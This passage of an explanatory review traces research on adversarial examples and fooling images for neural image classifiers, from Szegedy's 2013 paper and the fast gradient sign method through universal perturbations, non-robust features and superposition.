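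Small pockets would explain why random noise does so little harm and why nobody had found the problem in ordinary testing, but not why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. If the pockets were small and irregular, there would be no reason to expect a second network, trained on other images, to have them in the same places. Goodfellow later listed the idea of small pockets among the misconceptions he corrected in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the website KDnuggets. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) blamed the problem on networks being too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting.

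The 2013 paper also analyzes mathematically how much a small change can grow as it passes through a network. For each layer, Szegedy and colleagues computed a number L such that a change of size s in the layer's input can alter its output by at most L times s. Multiplying the values of L for all the layers gives a limit for the whole network. AlexNet's layers had values from 2.75 to 11. Even if all eight layers had the lowest value, the product would be more than 3,000, so the analysis allows a tiny change to have a large effect.

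These are only upper limits, however, so a high one doesn't prove that a harmful change exists. A low limit would guarantee that small changes can't do much. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that the analysis did not attempt to explain transfer. They proposed penalizing high limits during training to make networks more stable.

In November 2014, a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University discussed the paper. The presenter's slides, published five years later as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, call the analysis unpersuasive because it gives one limit for all possible inputs and explains little about what happens near a particular picture. The presenter suggested that even ten million training images leave large gaps in a space with so many dimensions. Ordinary training rewards a network only for its answers on those images,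 so a network can meet its training objective and still behave erratically in between. The presenter also wanted someone to try the attack on a support vector machine, apparently unaware that Biggio and colleagues had published such a test the year before.

### A first attempt at a remedy

Szegedy and colleagues also tried training networks on adversarial examples. Programmers already trained image classifiers on shifted or distorted copies of their pictures, but they chose these distortions in advance, without regard to the network's errors. An adversarial example is a picture that a particular network currently gets wrong. Training on such examples resembled an existing practice in computer vision, in which programmers find the training pictures that a model gets wrong and give them more weight in the next round.

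The researchers ran the trial on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training images and continually replaced part of the pool with new examples made against the current network. The network's error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2 percent. A network of the same size reached 1.6 percent with weight decay alone, and about 1.3 percent with careful use of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training.

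Szegedy and colleagues saw this improvement only when they perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the input images, and trained the layers above on the results. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most.

They called the experiment preliminary and gave figures only for ordinary digits. They did not report whether the trained network resisted a new attack, which a defender would need to know. The Carnegie Mellon presenter raised the same doubt, saying the training might just move the adversarial examples elsewhere.

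### The finding about single units

The first property the paper describes concerns individual units in a network rather than attacks. Researchers who wanted to know what a network had learned often examined its units one at a time. They chose a unit in one of the later layers, ran many pictures through the network and collected those that gave the unit its highest values. If the pictures had something in common, such as white flowers, they concluded that the unit detected white flowers.

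Szegedy and colleagues repeated this procedure, which looks for pictures that maximize the value of a single unit in a layer. They then looked for pictures that maximized a sum of all the layer's values, each multiplied by a randomly chosen weight. These pictures seemed to have just as much in common as those found with a single unit, both for AlexNet and for a network trained on MNIST digits. For AlexNet, one random sum picked out white dogs and another picked out dogs with brown heads.

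"Intriguing properties of neural networks" concluded that individual units have no special status and that the information about what a picture shows lies in a layer's values taken together. If this is right, a researcher who labels one unit a "flower detector" has chosen it arbitrarily, because countless weighted combinations of units would have looked equally meaningful.

The evidence was a visual impression, and the presenter of the Carnegie Mellon slides points out that people are very good at finding themes in things that have none. The presenter cites a 2009 experiment in which people who saw lists of random words came up with descriptions such as "related to motel service". This weakens the older practice of interpreting single units just as much as it weakens the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues. The presenter also asked what people would see in an equally large group of randomly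 chosen pictures. That comparison would show how much of the apparent meaning comes from the viewer. Ryan Tibshirani, who was in the audience, suggested that the pictures for single units might still be more typical of their kind than those for random combinations.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* owes its reputation to the other property. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, named it runner-up to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* for its first Test of Time award, which considered papers from the 2013 and 2014 meetings. In its announcement, ICLR (2024) credited the runner-up with helping to start research on both attacks and defences, and did not mention the finding about single units.

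## What did the panda and the unrecognisable images of 2014 show?

In December 2014, two groups posted papers whose pictures are still the best known in the subject. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" after a change no viewer could see. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed patterns and static in which people saw nothing recognisable, but which a network labelled "starfish" or "baseball" with more than 99 percent confidence. The Carnegie Mellon presenter concluded in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* that people and deep networks must divide images into categories very differently.

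Nguyen and colleagues called their pictures "fooling images". These count as adversarial examples only in the broad sense, because they are not altered versions of correctly classified images. Goodfellow distinguished them from adversarial examples at the time and called them "rubbish class examples", meaning inputs that should not get any of the available labels.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the fact that an ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should therefore ignore changes smaller than that. The researchers showed that even a linear classifier can respond strongly to such small changes if the image has enough pixels.

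Suppose the classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ from n pixel values, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. Changing xᵢ by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds or subtracts ε according to the sign of each weight, as in Karpathy's ten-number example:

η = ε sign(w).

Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the score rises by

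ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight. The largest change to any one pixel is still ε, however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007, the score can rise by about 1,050 times the average weight. If the signs were random and the weights were equal in size, the typical effect would be only about 2.7 times the average weight, because it would grow with the square root of the number of values.

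Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly. A common building block, the rectified linear unit, returns its input unchanged if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. Designers prefer these units because they make networks easier to train. Networks built from smoother, S-shaped units also need careful tuning to keep them in the range where they respond almost linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linear behaviour, which makes training easier, also makes networks easy to fool.

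### One step in place of a search

If a network is nearly linear around a given picture, an attacker can treat its gradient there as the list of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues called the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker computes whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, ignores by how much, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two labels, no other perturbation that changes each value by at most ε raises the loss more, but for a deep network the method only approximates the most damaging perturbation.

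The fast method needs only one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one training step on one picture. The L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many gradients for each value of its penalty c, and had to be repeated for other values. In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard timed both methods on a laptop. For a network that classified MNIST digits, the fast method took 20 milliseconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds. For a network that classified small colour photographs, they took 180 milliseconds and more than 50 seconds.

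However, the fast method needed much larger changes than L-BFGS. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest ε that made each network mislabel 90 percent of the images. Measured by the L2 norm, the perturbations were four times as large for the digits and five times as large for the photographs. The method is therefore a poor way to find the smallest change that makes a network mislabel an image, but it was fast enough for researchers to make new adversarial examples at every step of training.

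### The panda

In the panda figure, Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, labelled "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. After they added the perturbation, GoogLeNet labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

The middle picture, a square of coloured noise, shows the pattern of the perturbation, using only the signs of the gradient at full strength. Goodfellow and colleagues multiplied this pattern by 0.007 before adding it, so the printed noise is about 140 times stronger than the change to the panda. The noise is not a faint picture of a gibbon, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with only 8.2 percent confidence. The formula moves a picture away from its correct label without specifying a new one, and for this picture the new label happened to be "gibbon".

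Goodfellow later explained that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers the network takes as input and was too small to alter the 8-bit image used for publication. The paper's caption says only that 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. Patterson gives the arithmetic in *Adversarial Examples*, a set of student slides from the University of Toronto, but misplaces both decimal points. The value 0.007 is just under 1/2⁷, which is about 0.0078. If one step is 1/2⁷, each colour value changed by about nine-tenths of a step, which ordinary rounding would turn into a full step, so Goodfellow's statement doesn't follow from the caption. Both accounts do imply that no value changed by more than about one step in 255, which nobody could see.

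If Goodfellow's account is right, the two printed pandas are the same image, and saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would have erased the perturbation. The figure would then show how a network responds to numbers fed into it directly, rather than to a file an attacker could have uploaded.

The panda is also a single example, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, cites tests by Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet pictures, in which the fast method produced error rates of about 63 to 69 percent with ε between 2 and 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. Roughly a third of the altered pictures still got the right label, even though the changes were larger than the panda's.

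### Handwritten digits before and after training

Most of the paper's measurements come from MNIST digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing a pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white is easy to see. Across all 784 pixels, the change has an L2 norm of 7, more than twice the distance between the closest pair of different digits in Goodfellow's comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this limit by arguing that each pixel essentially records either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits.

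A linear classifier mislabelled 99.9 percent of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each return the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4 percent. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6 percent.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained maxout networks on adversarial examples. They minimized the average of two losses, one for the ordinary image and one for the same image after a fast gradient sign step against the current network. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

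Training with random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, leaving error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 percent for two kinds of noise. The benefit therefore came from the direction of the changes.

Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94 percent to 0.84 percent. A larger network averaged 0.78 percent over five runs with adversarial training, compared with 1.14 percent without it. These gains are small, but in 2014 they were part of the case for studying adversarial examples, since the training could be useful even if nobody attacked the network.

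The 17.9 percent error rate is for adversarial examples made against the network itself with the same one-step attack it had trained on. The network also misclassified 19.6 percent of the examples made against the original network. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report how it would have done against a slower, stronger search, and this became the main question about later adversarial training.

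### How well the evidence fits the linear account

The success of such a simple attack was evidence for the linear account, since a one-step method should fail if the loss curves sharply around each image. Goodfellow and colleagues also took a digit and gradually increased ε along the attack's direction. They found wrong labels over long, unbroken stretches of the line, which contradicted the proposal by Szegedy and colleagues a year earlier that adversarial examples lie in "pockets".

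Broad regions would also help to explain transfer, because a second network with similar weights would go wrong in much the same places. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits against a maxout network and gave them to a shallow linear classifier. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives high scores only to inputs close to stored patterns, gave the same wrong label as the maxout network in 54.3 percent of such cases. The researchers acknowledged that linear behaviour doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

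The RBF network mislabelled 55.4 percent of digits altered with the fast method, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on ordinary digits. However, RBF networks generalize poorly, and deeper versions that resisted attack made many errors even on the training images.

Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

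### Breeding pictures for a label

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognisable images that would show what a network's categories looked like. They used AlexNet for ImageNet categories and a smaller network for MNIST digits.

Their main method was an evolutionary search, which imitates breeding. The program keeps the best image found so far for each label. At each step it picks one of these images at random, makes random changes to a copy and runs the copy through the network. If the copy gets a higher confidence for any label than that label's current best image, it replaces that image. The search uses only the network's confidences and needs no gradient.

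Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of representing an image. In the direct encoding, the program stores the colour of every pixel separately, starts from random values and changes them individually. The results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, the program stores a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns a colour. This network combines simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so one change to it can affect the whole picture, and the results tend to have symmetry and repeated motifs. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked.

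For the digits, images from both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 percent within 200 generations and looked nothing like handwriting. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, images from the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59 percent over the thousand labels, although confidence exceeded 99 percent for 45 of them. Images from the indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence for real photographs that it labelled correctly was 86.7 percent, so its confidence did little to distinguish real objects from patterns.

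Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, starting from the average of the ImageNet pictures plus a little noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the network's confidence in a chosen label. The resulting images reached 99.99 percent confidence and were mostly unrecognisable. Adding blurring and penalties for extreme pixel values made the images easier to recognise but usually lowered the confidence.

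### Patterns with a trace of the object

These images had some features of the objects they were labelled as, so calling them pictures of nothing is a slight exaggeration. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People would not have named the objects unprompted, but could often see the connection once they knew the label. Nguyen and colleagues submitted some of the images to a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The jury, which accepted 35.5 percent of entries, accepted the images and gave them an award.

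Many of the images repeated a single motif. When the researchers erased some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell a little. They inferred that the network had learned small and medium-sized features of objects more than their overall structure. They reasoned that a network that had learned the structure should become less confident when an image shows far more buttons than a real object would have.

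Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation was that a classifier learns where to draw boundaries between labels, but not which images are plausible. The region it assigns to "starfish" can therefore extend far beyond images that look like starfish, and the classifier can be very confident about an image deep inside that region. The researchers suggested that a generative model, which also estimates how probable an image is, might be harder to fool, but no such model worked well on ImageNet at the time. Goodfellow and colleagues had tested one generative model on MNIST and found that it mislabelled 97.5 percent of digits altered with the fast method. That counts against generative training as a general remedy, but the test used altered digits rather than fooling images.

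The networks shared some of these weaknesses. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet's label for 20.7 percent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. Guessing among a thousand labels would match about 0.1 percent of the time.

### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to stop the network from being fooled by giving fooling images from the indirect encoding their own label and training it again. This didn't help for the digits. They repeatedly retrained the network and evolved new fooling images, until a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The fifteenth network still gave new unrecognisable images a median confidence of 99.15 percent.

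The ImageNet result was more encouraging. Training a new network with 9,000 fooling images lowered the median confidence that the search could reach from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling category. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the indirect encoding, which would explain why evolving more images in that style had become difficult. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the network would respond to other kinds of fooling images.

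### Whether the search was necessary

In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that fooling a network did not require thousands of generations of evolution, except perhaps on ImageNet. They gave random noise to a network trained on MNIST and counted any confidence above 50 percent as an error, which produced an error rate of 98.35 percent. An RBF network made no errors, but a linear classifier made errors on 59.8 percent of the noise images, so the problem was not limited to deep networks.

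Networks tend to give random noise only a few of the possible labels. None of the MNIST network's false detections were 8s, for instance. Nguyen and colleagues had wanted an image for every label, so Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step toward a chosen label to the noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, this worked 75.3 percent of the time on average, but only 24.7 percent of the time for airplanes. They concluded that the elaborate patterns in the evolved images came from the way the search represented images and were not needed to fool a network.

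Later experiments support them on this point, even for ImageNet. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the original searches on AlexNet and got similar median confidence scores, 25.89 percent for the direct encoding and 90.81 percent for the indirect one. When the direct search ran about six times as long for each label, its median rose to 99.91 percent, so the low scores for static in 2014 were mostly due to short searches.

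They then tried an even simpler search. It starts with a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change only if the confidence in the chosen label rises. After 50,000 attempts per label, the median confidence was 96.85 percent for AlexNet, 98.02 percent for ResNet-50 (a later design of the same general type), and 99.61 percent for ViT-B/16 (a newer transformer design). The search had changed less than 4 percent of the pixels, leaving the rest black.

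Gupta and colleagues also retrained all three networks with a category for fooling images. With up to 150,000 attempts per label, the simple search still reached medians above 97 percent. The evolutionary search with the indirect encoding reached 83.97 percent on the retrained AlexNet, far above the 11.7 percent reported in 2014. These last two results are not directly comparable, because Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of each network, while Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs in full for about ten days.

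## Why do such small changes work?

According to the linear account of 2014, tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score also grows with the number of pixels. If an image has twice as many pixels and the weights stay the same size, an attacker can shift the score twice as far, but the original score is also about twice as large.

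They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 to 200 pixels square, which gave them 51 times as many pixels. At either size, a linear support vector machine mislabelled 2.7 percent of ordinary digits, and an attacker had to change each pixel by a typical amount of about 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make it mislabel 99 percent of them. The extra pixels did not help the attacker. But they came from interpolation, which added hardly any new detail, so the test provides little evidence about photographs that are more detailed.

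Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and gave equal weight to all the pixels on the right. An attacker could change its answer only by turning the black half grey and then white, which would change a person's answer too. Linearity and a large number of pixels are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

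### Tilted boundaries

Their own explanation starts from the observation that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. If the images are dots on a sheet of paper, the classifier's boundary is a second sheet that cuts through the first along the line between two classes. The second sheet separates the dots equally well at any angle. When it stands upright, a dot has to move all the way to the line to change sides, but when it lies almost flat against the paper, a small move off the page is enough. Ordinary test images all lie on the page, so they don't reveal the tilt, and random noise seldom moves a dot in the right direction.

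The same thing happens if the paper has a little thickness. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the variance of the images is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 percent of the images, but it brings the boundary about six times closer to the average image of each class.

Tanay and Griffin blamed the tilt on overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidental details of its training images. They trained classifiers on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularization, a penalty that discourages overfitting. With the strongest penalty, the attack made one digit look more like the other. With the weakest, a much smaller, noise-like perturbation was enough to fool the classifier, which also made more errors on new digits. They suggested that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same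 problem, but they did not test this and did not know how to regularize such networks effectively.

### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single perturbations that work on most images, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each image. This suggests that different images have related weak spots. Their method starts with an empty perturbation and goes through a set of images. If an image keeps its label under the current perturbation, the method finds the smallest extra change that would move the image to the boundary and adds it to the total. If the total is then too large, the method brings it back within a size limit. It repeats this until enough of the images have changed labels.

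Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet pictures to compute a single perturbation for each of six networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. On 50,000 new pictures, these perturbations changed between 77.8 and 93.7 percent of the networks' labels, including labels that were already wrong. Even a perturbation computed from 500 pictures, one for every two categories, changed more than 30 percent of GoogLeNet's labels. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed more than 53 percent of the labels given by each of the other five networks.

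If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, even the best universal perturbation would need to be about as large as a random one. But a random perturbation needs an L2 norm of about 20,000 to fool a network on a typical picture, while a norm of 2,000 was enough for a universal one. The researchers therefore computed the direction of the smallest successful perturbation for each of many pictures and found that these directions had much in common. A random perturbation restricted to the 100 most important directions changed 38 percent of labels, compared with 10 percent for an unrestricted one of the same size.

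This is good evidence against unrelated weak spots. It describes the shape of the boundaries, however, and leaves open why training produces that shape.

### Errors close to every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a problem simple enough for exact calculation. A classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and each point is given as a list of 500 numbers.

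They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search that followed the gradient along the surface of the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Tanay and Griffin's explanation doesn't cover these errors, because the search never left the surface where the ordinary inputs lie.

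Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that holds for any classifier. Let p be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier labels correctly and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 percent, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about one in a million.

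The proof uses the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from other points, with all of them in a cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1 percent of the surface is small and far from most places. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1 percent of the surface must extend almost to the equator and is close to nearly every point. Three quite different networks came near the theoretical limit.

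Gilmer and colleagues found that handwritten digits don't behave like this, and that errors can lie much farther away. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the measured distance was only 1.3. The error rate alone therefore doesn't explain why the errors of real networks are so close. Adversarial training is further evidence, since it can make a network harder to fool without reducing its ordinary errors.

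The weakness can also be avoided on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is nearly perfect there, even under attack. This is consistent with the theorem because the classifier makes almost no errors.

### Too few training images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* whether a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy is also large enough for robustness. In their main model, each input is a list of d numbers. Each number has one average in the first class and the negative of that average in the second, and the random variation around these averages is much larger than the averages.

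A single labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1 percent, because the random variation in individual numbers largely cancels out when the classifier adds many of them up. But the example's own random variation leaves an error in every weight, and an attacker who shifts each number by ε according to the sign of its weight exploits all these errors at once. More examples would average the errors out, but the number needed grows roughly as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better.

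They saw signs of the same problem on the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network learned to label almost all of its training images correctly under attack. On test images, it labelled only 47 percent correctly under attack (its robust accuracy), compared with about 87 percent without an attack. On MNIST, similar training reached about 90 percent under attack. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a classifier can remove small changes by rounding each pixel to one or the other.

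The extra images need not have labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into two parts: whether the classifier's answer is correct, and whether it stays the same when the image changes slightly. Checking the second part doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and adding unlabelled images improved robustness on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But according to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), more data sometimes makes a robust model less accurate on unaltered images.

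### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that images contain faint patterns that help predict the correct label but that people don't use. A classifier trained only for accuracy learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker can alter the faint ones without changing what a person sees.

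They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, let the correct label y be +1 or −1, and scale f so that its average is 0. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, that is, if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

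E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is called "non-robust". Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not.

To find out whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then took each training image, say a dog, chose another class, say "cat", and computed a small perturbation that made the network label the dog "cat". The perturbation had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, equivalent to changing every colour value by a little over 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. They stored the altered image with the label "cat". In the resulting training set, a person would consider practically every label wrong.

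Next they trained a new network from scratch on this set in the ordinary way, then tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels. If the perturbations had been meaningless noise that happened to cause errors in the first network, the second could have learned nothing useful from them.

The researchers chose the wrong labels in two ways. In the first, they picked each label at random, so what a person sees in a picture is almost unrelated to its label. In the second, they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, for example "cat" for every dog. This is a harder test because the new network could fit its training set by learning to label anything that looks like a dog as "cat", and would then mislabel every dog in the test images. The table gives the accuracies on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a set of nine broad groups such as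 dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Even in the harder test, the new network got 43.7 percent right, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. It must therefore have relied heavily on the perturbations, although a visible pattern was available. The patterns it learned also held for images that neither network had seen in training. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concludes that these patterns are not just noise in a particular training set. They are useful evidence about what a picture shows, even if people lack the visual acuity or the concepts to recognise them.

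In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated picture until the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original image, then gave it the original's label. The altered picture should contain the features that the robust network uses, while any others came from the unrelated picture and had no connection with the label.

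A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way labelled 85.4 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under attacks with an L2 norm of up to 0.25, its accuracy was 48.2 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for a network trained the same way on the original pictures. Part of the weakness must therefore come from the data. The adversarially trained network reached 82.5 percent under the same attacks, so training on the new pictures reproduced only some of its robustness.

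The proposal also explains transfer, because networks that learn from similar pictures tend to find the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Replies to the experiment

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with their replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit flaws in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and say that their experiments show only that non-robust features are one cause. The essay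 *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that transfer would be hard to explain if every adversarial example came from such a flaw.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined a more ordinary explanation of the high accuracies, that a perturbation pushing a dog toward "cat" might contain a faint trace of a visible cat feature, and the new network might have learned from that. Goh found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy when the wrong labels were random. This weakens the results for random labels, but the explanation is harder to apply to fixed labels, where the visible features of each picture point strongly to the wrong answer and a faint trace of the new class would have to outweigh them.

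Another objection is that the experiment was a form of distillation, the practice of training one network to copy another's answers. The second network may have reconstructed the first from many of its answers, whatever the perturbations contained. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered this objection in *Discussion and Author Responses*, in their reply to the comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. The experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. If it copies the features that the first network uses, those features must be useful on ordinary images, as the researchers had claimed. They also cited Nakkiran's examples, which agreed with the first network's answers just as well but failed to train a good second network.

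Another comment, Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that a useful non-robust feature can be a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this, but argued that such mixtures could not have produced their results, because a network that learned from the useless part would fail on ordinary images.

### Many features in few units

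More recent explanations look at how a network stores features internally. A layer with d units can represent d features without any overlap if it gives each one a direction at right angles to all the others. Networks appear to store many more than that by using directions that are not quite at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a later layer that tries to read feature j gets

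aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. An ordinary image activates only a few features, so this interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that no ordinary image produces, so that their interference adds up. The arithmetic resembles that of the linear account, with stored features in place of pixels.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 units. In general, the more features a network packed in, the easier it was to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. However, vulnerability dropped temporarily when features settled into pairs with opposite directions.

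The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition in it, so they trained a second network to reconstruct each layer's values from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of the classifier, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. A strong attack that took many gradient steps also raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. The one-step attack of 2014 raised it only to 128, which superposition does not explain as easily.

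Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) gave a more exact account in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, several inputs provide evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence, so the researchers could recalculate it after any change. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the researchers could predict their direction from the arrangement of the stored features. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual perturbations was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions gave about 0.

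The same account predicts when attacks transfer from one network to another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 percent of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then turned to vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. An attack that makes such a network misclassify a truck as a car also changes its scores for other classes, for instance raising "ship" and lowering "horse". They predicted these side effects from the weights of the last layer alone. The correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the ten CIFAR-10 classes were compressed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions.

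### Which explanations fit together

Ilyas and colleagues regard their explanation as compatible with Schmidt's, because a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image and so should need more images. They also suggest that universal perturbations consist of non-robust features, which would explain why a single pattern affects so many images. Stevinson and colleagues keep part of the linear account. In their view, a network's near-linearity lets attackers find useful directions by following the gradient, while superposition determines which directions are useful.

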